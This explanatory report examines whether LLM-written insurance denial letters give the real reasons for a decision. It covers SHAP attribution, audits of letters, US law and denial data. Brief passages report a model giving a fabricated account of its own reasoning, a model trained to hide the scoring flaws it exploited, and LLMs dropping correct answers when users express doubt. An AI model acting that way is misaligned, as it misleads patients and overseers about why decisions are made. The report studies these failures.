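People also give reasons that had nothing to do with their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often infer their reasons from common beliefs about why people choose things, and are right when those beliefs happen to include the true cause.

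An LLM trained on human writing will pick up the same beliefs, which may be why another model's explanation gave about nine-tenths of the benefit in the experiment by Mayne and colleagues. But these beliefs describe people more accurately than they describe models. People who say they carried the 1 usually did, because a teacher taught them the method in words. Haiku's explanation described how people add, which is a poor description of its own method. Models are also easier to study than people, because researchers can rerun a model thousands of times and suppress parts of its computation.

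Models may have some information about themselves beyond what they learn from human writing. Mayne and colleagues point to two non-medical studies. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The models did this better than other models trained on the same behaviour, but only on simple tasks. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. The best model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This ability is surprising but far too unreliable to identify which line of a patient's file led to a refusal.

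A false explanation is not necessarily a lie. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive, and a wrong account of a computation isn't evidence of that belief or intent. Lindsey and colleagues describe Haiku's claim about the calculator as "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speaking without regard for the truth. "Fabrication" is a politer word with much the same meaning.

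Some misleading explanations look like concealment, but Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble putting the most relevant factors into words. They asked GPT-5.2 about a car that would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When they swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which could suggest a hidden preference about gender. But in their income data, highly misleading explanations were no more common when the two people being compared differed in sex, race or age. They were about 1.4 times as common when the people differed in education and 1.25 times as common when they differed in occupation, and a model has no obvious reason to hide the influence of either.

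The model that learned not to mention the scoring flaws comes closer to deception, because its training specifically rewarded it for leaving out what influenced it. The people who deploy a model can also intend to deceive, whether or not the model itself can. An insurer's managers might know that the LLM writing their letters is never given the calculation, and send the letters anyway.

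## Checking explanations written by a separate system

To give the real reason for a decision in its letters, an insurer can pass the calculation to the LLM that writes them. For the day-16 predictor, the calculation is the short table of effects. Most real predictors have no such table because they combine many inputs in ways that one number per input cannot fully describe, so engineers have to estimate one. The estimated table may misrepresent the predictor, and the LLM may then describe the table incorrectly. Most of the studies below test only for the LLM's errors.

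### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a score for its share of a prediction. The most widely used method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which adapts a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Start with a blank record, for which the invented predictor gives the average stay of 14 days. Add the patient's details one at a time and note how far each one moves the prediction. Then repeat this for every possible order and take the average:

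Shapley value of a detail = average over all orders of (prediction after adding it − prediction before adding it)

The order makes no difference in the day-16 predictor because diagnosis always adds 3 days and the daughter always removes 2. The Shapley values are therefore the numbers in the original table, and adding them to the starting point gives the prediction: 14 + 3 + 1 − 2 + 0 = 16.

The order in which details are added matters when they interact. Suppose the insurer changes the predictor so that living with a daughter removes 2 days only if the patient can walk, on the theory that she could not lift a parent who can't walk. This patient's prediction is still 16 days, but because the 2-day reduction now requires both details, whichever is added second is credited with all of it.

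| Order | Effect of adding walking | Effect of adding the daughter |
|---|---|---|
| Walking before daughter | 0 days | −2 days |
| Daughter before walking | −2 days | 0 days |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−1 day** | **−1 day** |

The scores still add up: 14 + 3 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 16.

With 20 inputs there are more than a million possible combinations, so SHAP software uses mathematical shortcuts or tests only a sample of them. It also needs a way to leave an input out, since many predictors can't run with a missing value. A common solution is to fill the gap with values from other patients, but this can produce impossible patients like those Mayne and colleagues found in machine-made edits.

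### From scores to sentences

*Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* describes a typical design, used in a system that monitors heart rhythm. Software inserts into a prompt the prediction, the starting value and the factors with the largest scores. Each factor has its measured value, its score and a plus or minus sign. The LLM then writes a report for the clinician.

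For the original day-16 predictor, the prompt would list diagnosis (+3), the daughter (−2) and age (+1). The LLM could still get the letter wrong in several ways:

| Error | What the letter might say |
|---|---|
| Wrong direction | "Patients with your diagnosis need less time here." |
| Wrong order | "Your age affected the prediction more than your living arrangements." |
| Dropped factor | It mentions diagnosis and age but not the daughter. |
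| Added medical cause | "You can walk 50 feet with a walker." |
| Misread number | "Our software predicted that you would need 14 days." |

The last mistake is confusing the average patient's stay with the prediction for this patient. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) found that ChatGPT sometimes made this mistake when reading SHAP charts, and added definitions of the two quantities to the prompt to prevent it.

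The software can also drop a factor before the LLM writes anything. If it passed on only the factor with the largest score, the LLM would have to explain a refusal using the diagnosis, even though the diagnosis lengthened the predicted stay.

### Error rates in clinical explanations

Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, built a model to predict whether a patient with a mental health condition would return to an emergency department within 30 days. To generate explanations of the predictions, they gave an LLM the SHAP scores, the patient's details, statistics about other patients and the risk cut-offs. A medical student and a graduate student each checked 100 explanations and judged that 99 represented the scores correctly.

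This result is encouraging, but the check may have been loose. In Ahmed and colleagues' example, an explanation's top factor passed if it was at or near the top of the SHAP summary plot. That plot pools many patients, so an explanation could pass by naming a factor that matters for most people but not for the patient in question. The two reviewers also agreed perfectly on all four criteria, including medical consistency and logic, which is unusual for such judgments.

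*NEURON* (2026), which describes another clinical system, reports that the system's explanations covered 94% of the total weight of the SHAP scores and scored higher than raw SHAP output on measures of how well people could understand them (0.807 against 0.558 overall). Coverage shows that an explanation mentions the important factors, but it would not detect an explanation that reversed a factor's direction.

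LLMs do much worse when they have to guess the factors. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, gave a small Llama model intensive-care patients' data and a predictor's estimate of their risk of death, but no SHAP scores. They then compared the factors in its explanations with the three largest SHAP scores, using the Jaccard index:

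overlap = factors on both lists / factors on either list

Two three-factor lists that share one factor score 1/5, or 0.2. The average score across 14 patients was 0.171, and for half of them the lists shared no factors.

Zhu and colleagues also split the task into four steps, including one that applied clinical guidelines. The explanations then used guidelines far more (0.762 against 0.143) and scored slightly higher for plausibility, but their overlap with the SHAP factors fell to 0.077. The test covered only 14 patients and one small model, so the drop could be due to chance. But the extra steps gave the LLM no information about the predictor, so there was no reason to expect them to make the explanations more faithful.

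Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, likewise found only modest agreement between a predictor's SHAP ranking and the factors an LLM prioritised for patients with bleeding in the brain. The LLM was making its own predictions, so its factors didn't need to match the ranking. But the result suggests that an LLM's medical knowledge is a poor guide to what drives a separate predictor.

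### Why refusals attract false reasons

The most detailed count of errors comes from outside medicine. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, used 400 unfavourable predictions about borrowers, employees, school students and law school applicants. They paired each with a refusal or other unwelcome decision, then gave five LLMs the person's details, the cut-off and the three factors with the largest SHAP scores. Another LLM extracted the claims from each explanation for comparison with the scores. The researchers checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 completely correct.

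| Model | Correct values | Correct direction | Correct order | Top three factors mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 99.9% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 97.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 94.3% |

These percentages are for individual factors, so a letter with three factors is more likely to contain an error. If the errors were independent, about 4% of Claude's three-factor explanations and 64% of GPT-4o-mini's would get at least one direction wrong. The more expensive models were more accurate, which matters for an insurer choosing a cheap model to write letters in bulk.

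In 86% of the errors in direction, the explanation presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these plausible falsehoods. In the employee data, for example, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had experience in that range, so the errors affected women more often. The model gave the correct direction for the most important factor to 70% of men but only 37% of women.

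A refusal can lead an LLM to invent a reason, as happened with the student data. For a third of the students, all three top factors pointed towards passing. Two of the models nevertheless described some of these factors as risks, and told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

Those students had to take remedial classes mainly because the researchers had set the cut-off at a 10% predicted risk of failure. The honest explanation would have been that their risk was fairly low but above the cut-off. The day-16 refusal is similar, since two of the three largest scores (diagnosis and age) favour a longer stay. An LLM generating reasons for the refusal might well present the diagnosis as one.

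Some models also added health as a cause, although the prompt stated that the predictor had not used it. When Van den Bulck and colleagues changed a student's recorded health to "bad", the share of GPT-4o-mini's explanations that mentioned health rose from 2% to 44%. Nearly half of its mentions of health described it as affecting the outcome. This error is more likely in a denial letter, because a medical record contains many facts that the predictor never used but that sound like good reasons.

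Automatic checks can catch many of these mistakes. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), one LLM writes the explanation and another extracts each factor's order, direction and value. A simple program compares these with the SHAP table and sends any errors back for revision. In the best setup, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the LLM, three rounds cut the number of explanations containing errors by 90%. The method can correct only errors that appear in what the second LLM extracts. He and Martens also acknowledge that such measures assume the SHAP table describes the predictor faithfully.

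That assumption matters because an LLM that closely follows a SHAP table will also repeat the table's mistakes. *How good is my story?* (2024), which introduced these three measures for LLM-written explanations, tested LLMs on SHAP tables with the order of the factors reversed and their signs flipped. The LLMs almost always repeated the false order.

### Why a perfect narration can still mislead

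Shapley values measure less than most patients want to know. With the altered predictor, an LLM could correctly report that living with a daughter shortened the predicted stay by one day. The patient would naturally conclude that living alone would have meant one more day of care, but the prediction would have risen by two days, to 18, because the daughter's effect depends on the patient's walking. Deleting the walking from the record would also have given 18. The score of −1 is correct as an average over the orders in which facts can be added, but no single change to this record shifts the prediction by one day.

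The scores also explain the predicted stay rather than the refusal. They would have been the same on day 15, when the insurer was still paying. A letter that describes every score accurately but leaves out the rule "stop when the stay reaches the prediction" omits the reason a 16-day prediction led to a refusal.

Errors in the estimate add to these problems. LIME, another attribution method, fits a simpler model to the predictor's behaviour around one case. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) found that LIME often highlighted trivial words in long hospital discharge summaries. Its scores can also vary between runs because it uses random samples. Atakishiyev and colleagues warn more generally that a simplified model may not accurately explain the original.

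SHAP can fail badly on more complex systems. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of altering those features. The scores had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects and no reliable relationship with their direction. A predictor with a few clearly defined inputs should be much easier to describe, but the only way to know whether SHAP describes it accurately is to change the inputs and see how the output changes.

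### Explanations that give way when challenged

A doctor who doubts a prediction may ask the LLM to defend it. *A Pilot Study on Doubt Robustness of LLMs in Clinical Prediction Explanation*, from the 2026 machine learning conference ICLR, tested how LLMs respond to doubt, using a collection of intensive-care records called MIMIC-III. The researchers had LLMs explain predictions of whether patients would die in hospital and state whether they agreed with the predictions, then expressed doubt. Models tuned to follow instructions often reversed their position. Reasoning models sometimes did too, but less often.

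A doctor's doubt does not change the predictor or its output, so it should not change an explanation of how the predictor reached that output. It might change whether an LLM agrees with the output, since a good adviser might reconsider. But if doubt alone is enough to reverse the LLM's view, its original agreement had little value as a second opinion.

The pilot also found that the LLMs relied heavily on the predictor's output rather than on what had happened to the patient, and its researchers count this against the explanations' faithfulness. That seems partly mistaken, because an LLM can faithfully explain the basis for a wrong prediction. The greater concern is that the LLMs may find support for whatever number they receive, just as Haiku worked backwards from a suggested answer.

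*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) reports that nine leading LLMs could abandon their own correct diagnoses as pressure increased. Models that diagnosed well at first were not necessarily better at resisting the pressure.

### Insurance letters written for the patient's side

Researchers have published several tests of LLM-written letters of the kind doctors send to insurers to request approval or appeal a refusal. These letters argue for coverage and do not explain a decision, so the tests cannot measure faithfulness, but they do provide evidence on groundedness.

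In the DENIED-AI pilot, McCarthy, Ramalingam and colleagues (2026, *Decreasing Administrative Effort Related to Non-Approval of Image-guidED Procedures*) had four LLMs write appeals for one invented case of a denied radiology procedure, using three prompting techniques. Four radiologists reviewed the letters and flagged made-up content in 16 of 48 assessments. Radiology Business' *Large language models offer potential for helping appeal denied radiology claims* describes this as 16 of 48 letters, but also reports that there were only 12 letters, each with four reviewers.

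If each model wrote three letters, the reported percentages correspond to seven flags for ChatGPT-4o and nine for the other models, which ran offline. Depending on how often reviewers flagged the same letter, 5 to 12 of the 12 letters could have contained made-up content. The reviewers agreed no better than chance when scoring content and grammar, so their flags may also be unreliable.

References are easier to verify. The letters contained 44 of them. The offline models had invented 80% of theirs, and ChatGPT-4o had invented 29%. The reviewers still thought the letters would be useful as templates in 73% of cases.

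Newer models still have this problem. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* checked 300 references that GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 generated on intensive care for brain conditions. It found mistakes in 55%, including 28.3% that matched no existing publication.

**Requests for kidney drugs.** *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* (Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 29 letters written by ChatGPT-5. It found a false statement in only one letter, which cited an irrelevant trial, and judged the citations valid in 27. But six letters had incorrect diagnosis codes, most of which placed a patient's kidney disease at stage 3b when the test results indicated the milder stage 3a. A wrong stage is also a false statement about the patient, so the count of one letter with a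 false statement is too low.

A letter can leave out something important without stating anything false. The letter requesting eculizumab, a drug that raises the risk of meningococcal infection, did not mention the required vaccination or preventive treatment.

**Requests with every fact supplied.** Awan and Raza (2026), in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, gave three LLMs 45 invented cases complete with diagnoses, doses and treatment histories. They found no invented clinical facts in the 135 letters, but they checked only five in detail for such errors. Even if those five were a random sample, finding no errors in them would be compatible with as many as 45% of letters containing invented facts.

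The result is still plausible, because the LLMs had little need to fill gaps. Awan and Raza expect more errors with incomplete real records. The letters more often lacked administrative details. None of GPT-4o's 45 letters included a billing code, and about half of the letters from the other two models also lacked one.

An insurer's LLM would probably also make fewer factual errors if it received a complete record, but that would not make its stated reasons more faithful.

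### When the supplied evidence is dangerous

Following the supplied documents exactly can also produce a harmful answer. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) started with 203 questions about clinical trials, each paired with the relevant research papers, and replaced the real treatment throughout the question and papers with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance. The resulting dataset, MedCounterFact, has 809 altered cases. In some of them, the trials appear to show benefits from heroin or mustard gas.

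None of the nine LLMs tested refused to answer. Without the papers, the models were more likely to answer "uncertain" for the altered treatments, but with the papers, they mostly gave the answer that had been correct for the original treatment. Instructions to be sceptical helped little. Even with them, each model's rate of "uncertain" answers was, on average, less than 13 percentage points higher for altered treatments than for real ones. The models' reasoning sometimes flagged a problem and then explained it away, as when one model suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material.

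The questions often ask what "these studies" show, so a model that reports the result is partly doing what it was asked. Mo and colleagues accept that it is unclear where a model should stop following its evidence. But a doctor would surely question a trial of mustard gas, and Mo and colleagues found almost no point at which the models stopped.

Mo and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean following the evidence, which is closest to "groundedness" in this report. A perfectly grounded explanation can still be wrong if its source is wrong. If an insurer's policy wrongly denied coverage to anyone who could walk 50 feet, an LLM might accurately quote both the policy and the therapist's note in a denial letter. The letter would pass a check against those documents, even though CMS forbids its own contractors to use that reason alone.

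### How to audit one denial letter

An audit has to check the letter against both the documents and the decision. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* recommends recording which SHAP factors, cut-offs and reference entries contributed to each statement that an LLM writes. Such a log makes the audit easier, but reruns are still necessary to show what affected the decision. For the original day-16 letter, the steps would be:

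1. **Save the decision.** Keep the exact inputs that the predictor received, its version, the 16-day output, the rule that turned it into a refusal, and everything the LLM received. The patient's current record is not a substitute, because someone may have updated it since.
2. **List the stated reasons.** The letter gives one fact, that the patient can walk 50 feet with a walker, and draws one conclusion, that the patient no longer needs daily skilled care.
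3. **Match each reason to a source.** The therapist's note supports the 50 feet, and the policy requires a daily need for skilled care. No entry in the record supports the step from one to the other, so the auditor should ask who assessed the patient's need for care.
4. **Rerun the decision without each stated reason.** This is a deletion test, run on the predictor and the refusal rule.
5. **Look for what the letter omits.** Change every other input in turn, including those that seem medically irrelevant, and note any change that reverses the refusal.

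The reruns give the following results:

| Change to the inputs | Predicted stay | Decision on day 16 | In the letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 days | Refuse | – |
| Delete walking distance | 16 days | Refuse | Yes |
| Delete age | 15 days | Refuse | No |
| Delete diagnosis | 13 days | Refuse | No |
| Change "lives with a daughter" to "lives alone" | 18 days | Pay | No |

The letter therefore fails at steps 4 and 5.

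If an LLM makes the decision, those two steps also require repeated runs and grouped deletions. If a human reviewer makes it, the auditor cannot rerun the reviewer's judgment and needs to know what the reviewer saw, including any software recommendation.

A patient or doctor who has the letter, the medical record and the policy can complete only steps 2 and 3, and the day-16 letter would largely pass both. Outsiders normally lack the saved inputs, the refusal rule and a way to run the predictor, regardless of what records the law requires insurers to keep.

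The insurer could fix this without publishing its software by letting an independent auditor submit edited records to the version that made the decision and see the results. The auditor would also need a complete list of inputs, because nobody can test the effect of living with the daughter without knowing that the predictor uses information about who the patient lives with.

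## What insurers must tell patients, and what the record of denials shows

An auditor can rerun a decision only if the insurer has kept the inputs and has to share them. In the US, employer health plans and Medicare Advantage have separate federal rules, and each state adds its own. These laws create five kinds of duty: to give a reason, to use certain information, to have a person decide, to disclose the use of AI, and to keep records. An insurer can meet one duty and fail another, for example by having a doctor approve every denial but sending letters that misstate the reasons.

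### Employer health plans

The federal regulation for employer plans, *Claims procedure* (eCFR), requires a denial notice to give the "specific reason or reasons" for the denial and cite the relevant plan provisions, in wording meant for the patient to understand. If the plan relied on an internal rule, guideline or protocol, the notice must state it or offer a free copy. If the plan decided that care was not medically necessary, the notice must explain how that clinical judgment applies to the patient's circumstances or offer a free explanation.

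A plan can therefore send a short letter and leave the rest for patients who ask. Those patients have a right to free copies of everything the plan relied on, considered or generated while deciding. If the day-16 patient had belonged to an employer plan, the 16-day prediction would very probably count as something the plan generated, and "stop when the stay reaches the prediction" as a rule it relied on. But the patient would have to know to ask, and the letter about walking does not indicate that a prediction exists.

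Plans also need safeguards to verify that their decisions follow the plan's terms and, where appropriate, treat similar patients consistently. Patients can request the records that show this. But the duty covers decisions, not explanations, so an insurer that ended every patient's coverage on the predicted day would be consistent whatever reasons its letters gave.

The regulation does not require a clinician to make the first decision. If the patient appeals, the new reviewer cannot be the person who made that decision or someone who works under them. The reviewer also must not defer to the first decision and, if it involved medical judgment, must consult a health professional with suitable training. The plan must identify any "medical or vocational experts" whose advice it obtained, even if it ignored the advice. The regulation does not mention AI, and a plan could argue that a predictor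 is not such an expert. If a plan fails to follow these procedures, the patient can go to court without finishing the plan's appeals.

### Medicare Advantage and the 2026 rule on specific reasons

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a Medicare Advantage plan that refuses care must state "the specific reasons for the denial" and use approved language in a "readable and understandable form". CMS's *Notices and Forms* lists a standard notice for this purpose.

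According to the eCFR, when a plan decides whether care is medically necessary, it must also consider the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes, as well as Medicare's coverage criteria. A plan can write its own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, and it must publish them with the supporting evidence and rationale.

Under these requirements, the day-16 insurer would have to publish and justify the rule "stop when the stay reaches the prediction" if it is a coverage criterion. If the rule falls outside the permitted criteria, the insurer could not refuse care because of it. The insurer's best defence would be to say that the prediction was guidance and that the refusal was based on a reviewer's judgment, which might or might not be true.

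Doctors and nurses are supposed to make these decisions. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a plan's medical director to be a licensed physician, but its rule on medical necessity calls for the director's involvement only "where appropriate".

Since January 2026, another federal rule has required insurers to give a "specific reason" for each prior authorization they deny. According to CMS (2024), the rule covers Medicare Advantage plans, the public programmes Medicaid and CHIP, and plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. It does not apply to decisions about drugs. The reason goes to the doctor or facility that made the request, partly so that they can correct the request and resubmit it. The Medicaid version, in eCFR's *Prior authorization requirements*, places the reason in "the response to the provider". Insurers must still meet their existing duties to notify patients.

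CMS declined to define "specific reason", according to the law firm Manatt's analysis, *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*. Manatt quotes examples that include a reference to plan provisions and a citation to coverage criteria. The day-16 insurer could provide either by citing the policy's requirement of daily skilled care, without mentioning the prediction. Its actual sentence about walking is more specific, but walking played no part in the refusal.

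### Colorado, Texas and Arkansas

Researchers at the Colorado General Assembly counted 247 bills on AI and health introduced in at least 41 states since 2023. The texts from Colorado, Texas and Arkansas focus on different duties.

Colorado's governor signed HB26-1139 on June 2, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Colorado General Assembly, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, 2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026), the text that both chambers passed, requires insurers to ensure that an AI system used in utilization review bases its determinations on the patient's own clinical history and circumstances and does not rely "solely on group data, without reference to the individual's data".

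The day-16 predictor might comply with the law because it starts from an average stay, which is group data, but then adjusts for this patient's diagnosis, age and living situation. The law does not make clear whether living with a daughter counts as clinical information.

Colorado also requires insurers to keep documentation, audit logs and "model-governance records" that demonstrate compliance. They must tell state regulators where they use AI in the review process and how people oversee it. A denial based on medical necessity cannot rest solely on an AI system's output, and a clinician or other competent professional must review and approve it. The bill as introduced also applied this rule to delays, but the final text covers only denials.

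An auditor could rerun a decision if the logs include the exact inputs and the model version. But insurers need only keep enough records to show that they meet the law's requirements, and none of those requirements concerns the letter.

**Texas.** *S.B. No. 815* took effect in September 2025 and covers plans issued or renewed from January 2026. It bars utilization review organisations from using an automated system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". The law's definition of such a system includes software that only suggests or recommends a decision. These organisations can still use AI for administrative support and fraud detection, and the state insurance commissioner may inspect their use of automated systems at any time.

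A Texas denial notice must include the principal reasons, the clinical basis, and both a description and the source of the screening criteria. Texas previously required only the description or the source.

The Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1297* (2025) came closest to requiring a faithful explanation. As filed in January, it called for an explanation, "understandable at all literacy levels", of an algorithm's rationale for recommending that an insurer deny, delay or modify care. No letter could fully meet that standard, because some adults cannot read. The bill would also have made insurers disclose the algorithm and report how long a human reviewer examined each denial before signing it.

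FastDemocracy's *HB 1297* (2025) records that the House amended the bill in February and that its author withdrew it on April 1, 2025. Arkansas passed a separate law that year, Act 510, which requires additional disclosures about prior authorization, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams.

The table compares the main duties. A dash means that the provisions described above contain no such duty.

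| Text | Reason | Information to use | Human role | Disclosure of AI | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer plans | Specific reasons and plan provisions | Plan terms | New reviewer on appeal, who consults a professional on medical questions | – | Patient can request relevant records |
| Medicare Advantage | Specific reasons | Patient's history, clinical notes and Medicare's criteria | Medical director "where appropriate" | – | Plan publishes its own criteria |
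| 2026 federal rule | Specific reason, sent to the provider | – | – | – | Insurer publishes yearly totals |
| Colorado | – | Patient's own clinical information | Professional approves denials | To regulators | Audit logs |
| Texas | Principal reasons, clinical basis and criteria | – | Automated system cannot even partly make a denial | – | Commissioner can inspect use |
| Arkansas bill (withdrawn) | Algorithm's rationale | Patient's records and history | Clinician reviews and signs denials | To the public | Reviewer's time on each denial |

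None of these rules requires a test of whether the stated reason produced the decision. A notice that must give the reasons "for" a denial arguably breaks the law if it gives a made-up one, but proving that the reason was made up would usually take the reruns described in the letter audit. The Texas commissioner's power to inspect might cover such a test. The employer regulation is probably the most useful to patients, because a request for records could reveal that a prediction exists.

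### How often insurers refuse care and reverse themselves

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%, in whole or in part. Patients and providers appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers partly or fully overturned 80.7% of the ones appealed. That is roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, with about 3.6 million refusals never appealed. The share overturned ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene.

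The Inspector General of the US health department (HHS OIG) found an even higher rate for nursing facilities. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for admission in June 2024 at 19 insurers. These insurers cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage enrollees (PALTmed, 2026). They refused 12% of requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers overturned 95% of the appealed refusals.

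Half of the requests went through naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built nH Predict. It refused 14%, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests internally and 9% for other contractors. Insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's refusals on appeal. Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* gives an overturn rate of 99.7% for UnitedHealth's own plans. These figures raise doubts about naviHealth's reviews, but they don't show what the software contributed, because they cover admission requests and nH Predict generates its report at the start of a stay.

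Insurers also refused 40% of requests for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. The two groups may well differ medically, but an investigator could compare otherwise similar patients living in and outside nursing homes to check whether residence affected the decisions.

Some mistaken denials have nothing to do with AI. In 2022, HHS OIG examined a sample of payment requests that insurers had denied even though the requests met the rules. Most of the errors happened because people missed something, such as a document, during a manual review, or because insurers had not programmed or updated their systems correctly.

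### Why a reversal does not show that the letter was unfaithful

HHS OIG concludes from the 95% figure that some patients were initially denied necessary care, and that the denials nobody appealed are also a concern. This finding concerns whether the decisions were accurate. The four invented cases below show why an appeal reveals little about whether the denial letter gave the real reason.

| What led to the refusal | Reason in the letter | Faithful? | Result of an appeal |
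|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor forgot to send the therapist's notes | No therapy notes in the file | Yes | Overturned when the notes arrive |
| The reviewer overlooked the notes | No therapy notes in the file | Yes | Overturned when someone finds them |
| A predictor ended payment, but the patient still needs care | The patient can walk | No | Overturned |
| A predictor ended payment, and the patient no longer needs care | The patient can walk | No | Upheld |

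If the notes were missing, the refusal may have been correct on the evidence the insurer had. KFF acknowledges that missing documentation could explain some reversals. When a reviewer overlooks the notes, the letter is wrong about the file but accurately states why the reviewer refused.

Reversal rates also differ greatly between types of care. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that insurers overturned 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. For rehabilitation, the rate ranged from 14% to 86% across insurers. Such differences are weak evidence that letters about rehabilitation are more honest than letters about nursing facilities.

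The 95% covers only refusals that patients appealed. They appealed 18% of nursing-facility refusals, so insurers overturned about 17% of all such refusals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of mistakes among the unappealed refusals could be much lower than 95%. It could also be high if many patients were too ill to appeal or did not know how.

To use appeals to check whether insurers' stated reasons for denials were the real ones, an investigator would need each patient's original file, denial letter and appeal. If an insurer reversed a denial when the appeal contained nothing new about the stated reason, that reason would be suspect, although a second reviewer might have judged the same facts differently. Public data don't allow this comparison, and KFF notes that the figures don't separate types of service. The first metrics under the 2026 rule add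 little for Medicare Advantage. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* found that the approval, denial and appeal rates largely repeat what insurers already reported.

### Medicare's AI trial

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, uses prior authorization for far fewer services than Medicare Advantage. In January 2026 it began a trial called WISeR, which uses AI to help decide requests in six states. The trial covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, including some injections for back pain.

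*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes early complaints from doctors and patients, who called the trial "horrendous" and full of red tape. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma cattle farmer, had driven two and a half hours each way for a spinal injection every quarter for several years. In February he arrived and learned that he now needed approval, and he had to return about a month later for the injection. His clinic then asked him to come a third time to fill in a form about how he felt, but he did not go.

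Curry eventually got the injection, and his complaint was about the extra visits, so his experience is evidence that the trial can delay care but doesn't help us judge explanations.

### The nH Predict and PxDx lawsuits

*AI-Generated Denials*, Ziegler's 2026 article in the *Columbia Law Review*, describes lawsuits that bear more directly on who or what made the decision. Carol Clemens, one of the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth in Minnesota over nH Predict, entered a skilled nursing facility after a life-threatening collapse. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth refused to pay for more care ten days later, when she could not eat solid food, walk unaided or speak more than a few words at a time. She appealed, and the company rejected the appeal a day later, saying further care was "not medically necessary". Clemens went home, fell three days later and suffered a severe brain bleed.

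"Not medically necessary" is a conclusion that would not have told Clemens which fact to dispute. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used AI "in place of real medical professionals". If that is true and a predicted length of stay determined the refusal, the reason she received left out the basis for the decision, much as the day-16 letter does. Her condition makes the refusal look wrong, but it is not evidence of whether a predictor or a careless person was responsible. Plaintiffs in a Kentucky suit make similar allegations against Humana.

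The California suit against Cigna involves employer plans and concerns PxDx, software that checks whether a procedure matches the patient's diagnosis. The plaintiffs allege that Cigna automatically denied claims without the individual physician review it had promised. If Cigna refused a claim because of a mismatch on a list, it applied a fixed rule, and a faithful letter could simply say, "We do not cover this test for your diagnosis." The dispute would then be about whether a doctor had to look at the patient's case before Cigna applied the list.

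In 2025, federal judges dismissed parts of the UnitedHealth and Cigna suits and let other parts continue. The surviving claims against UnitedHealth included breach of contract. When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the rulings do not establish how either company made its decisions.

### Arguments over more specific reasons

Insurers say that human reviewers make all final denials. They approve more than 90% of prior authorization requests in full, and Ziegler acknowledges that review can protect patients from unnecessary or harmful treatment. KFF reports that insurers covering most Medicare Advantage enrollees agreed in 2025 to a voluntary effort to improve prior authorization.

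An insurer may also object that its criteria and software are proprietary. Secrecy protects a commercial product and makes a predictor harder to game, since a facility that knew the weights could word its records to lengthen the predicted stay. But Medicare Advantage plans already have to publish their own coverage criteria, and employer plans have to supply the internal rules they relied on. Neither duty clearly extends to a predictor's weights, though an insurer could send the faithful day-16 letter without revealing most of them.

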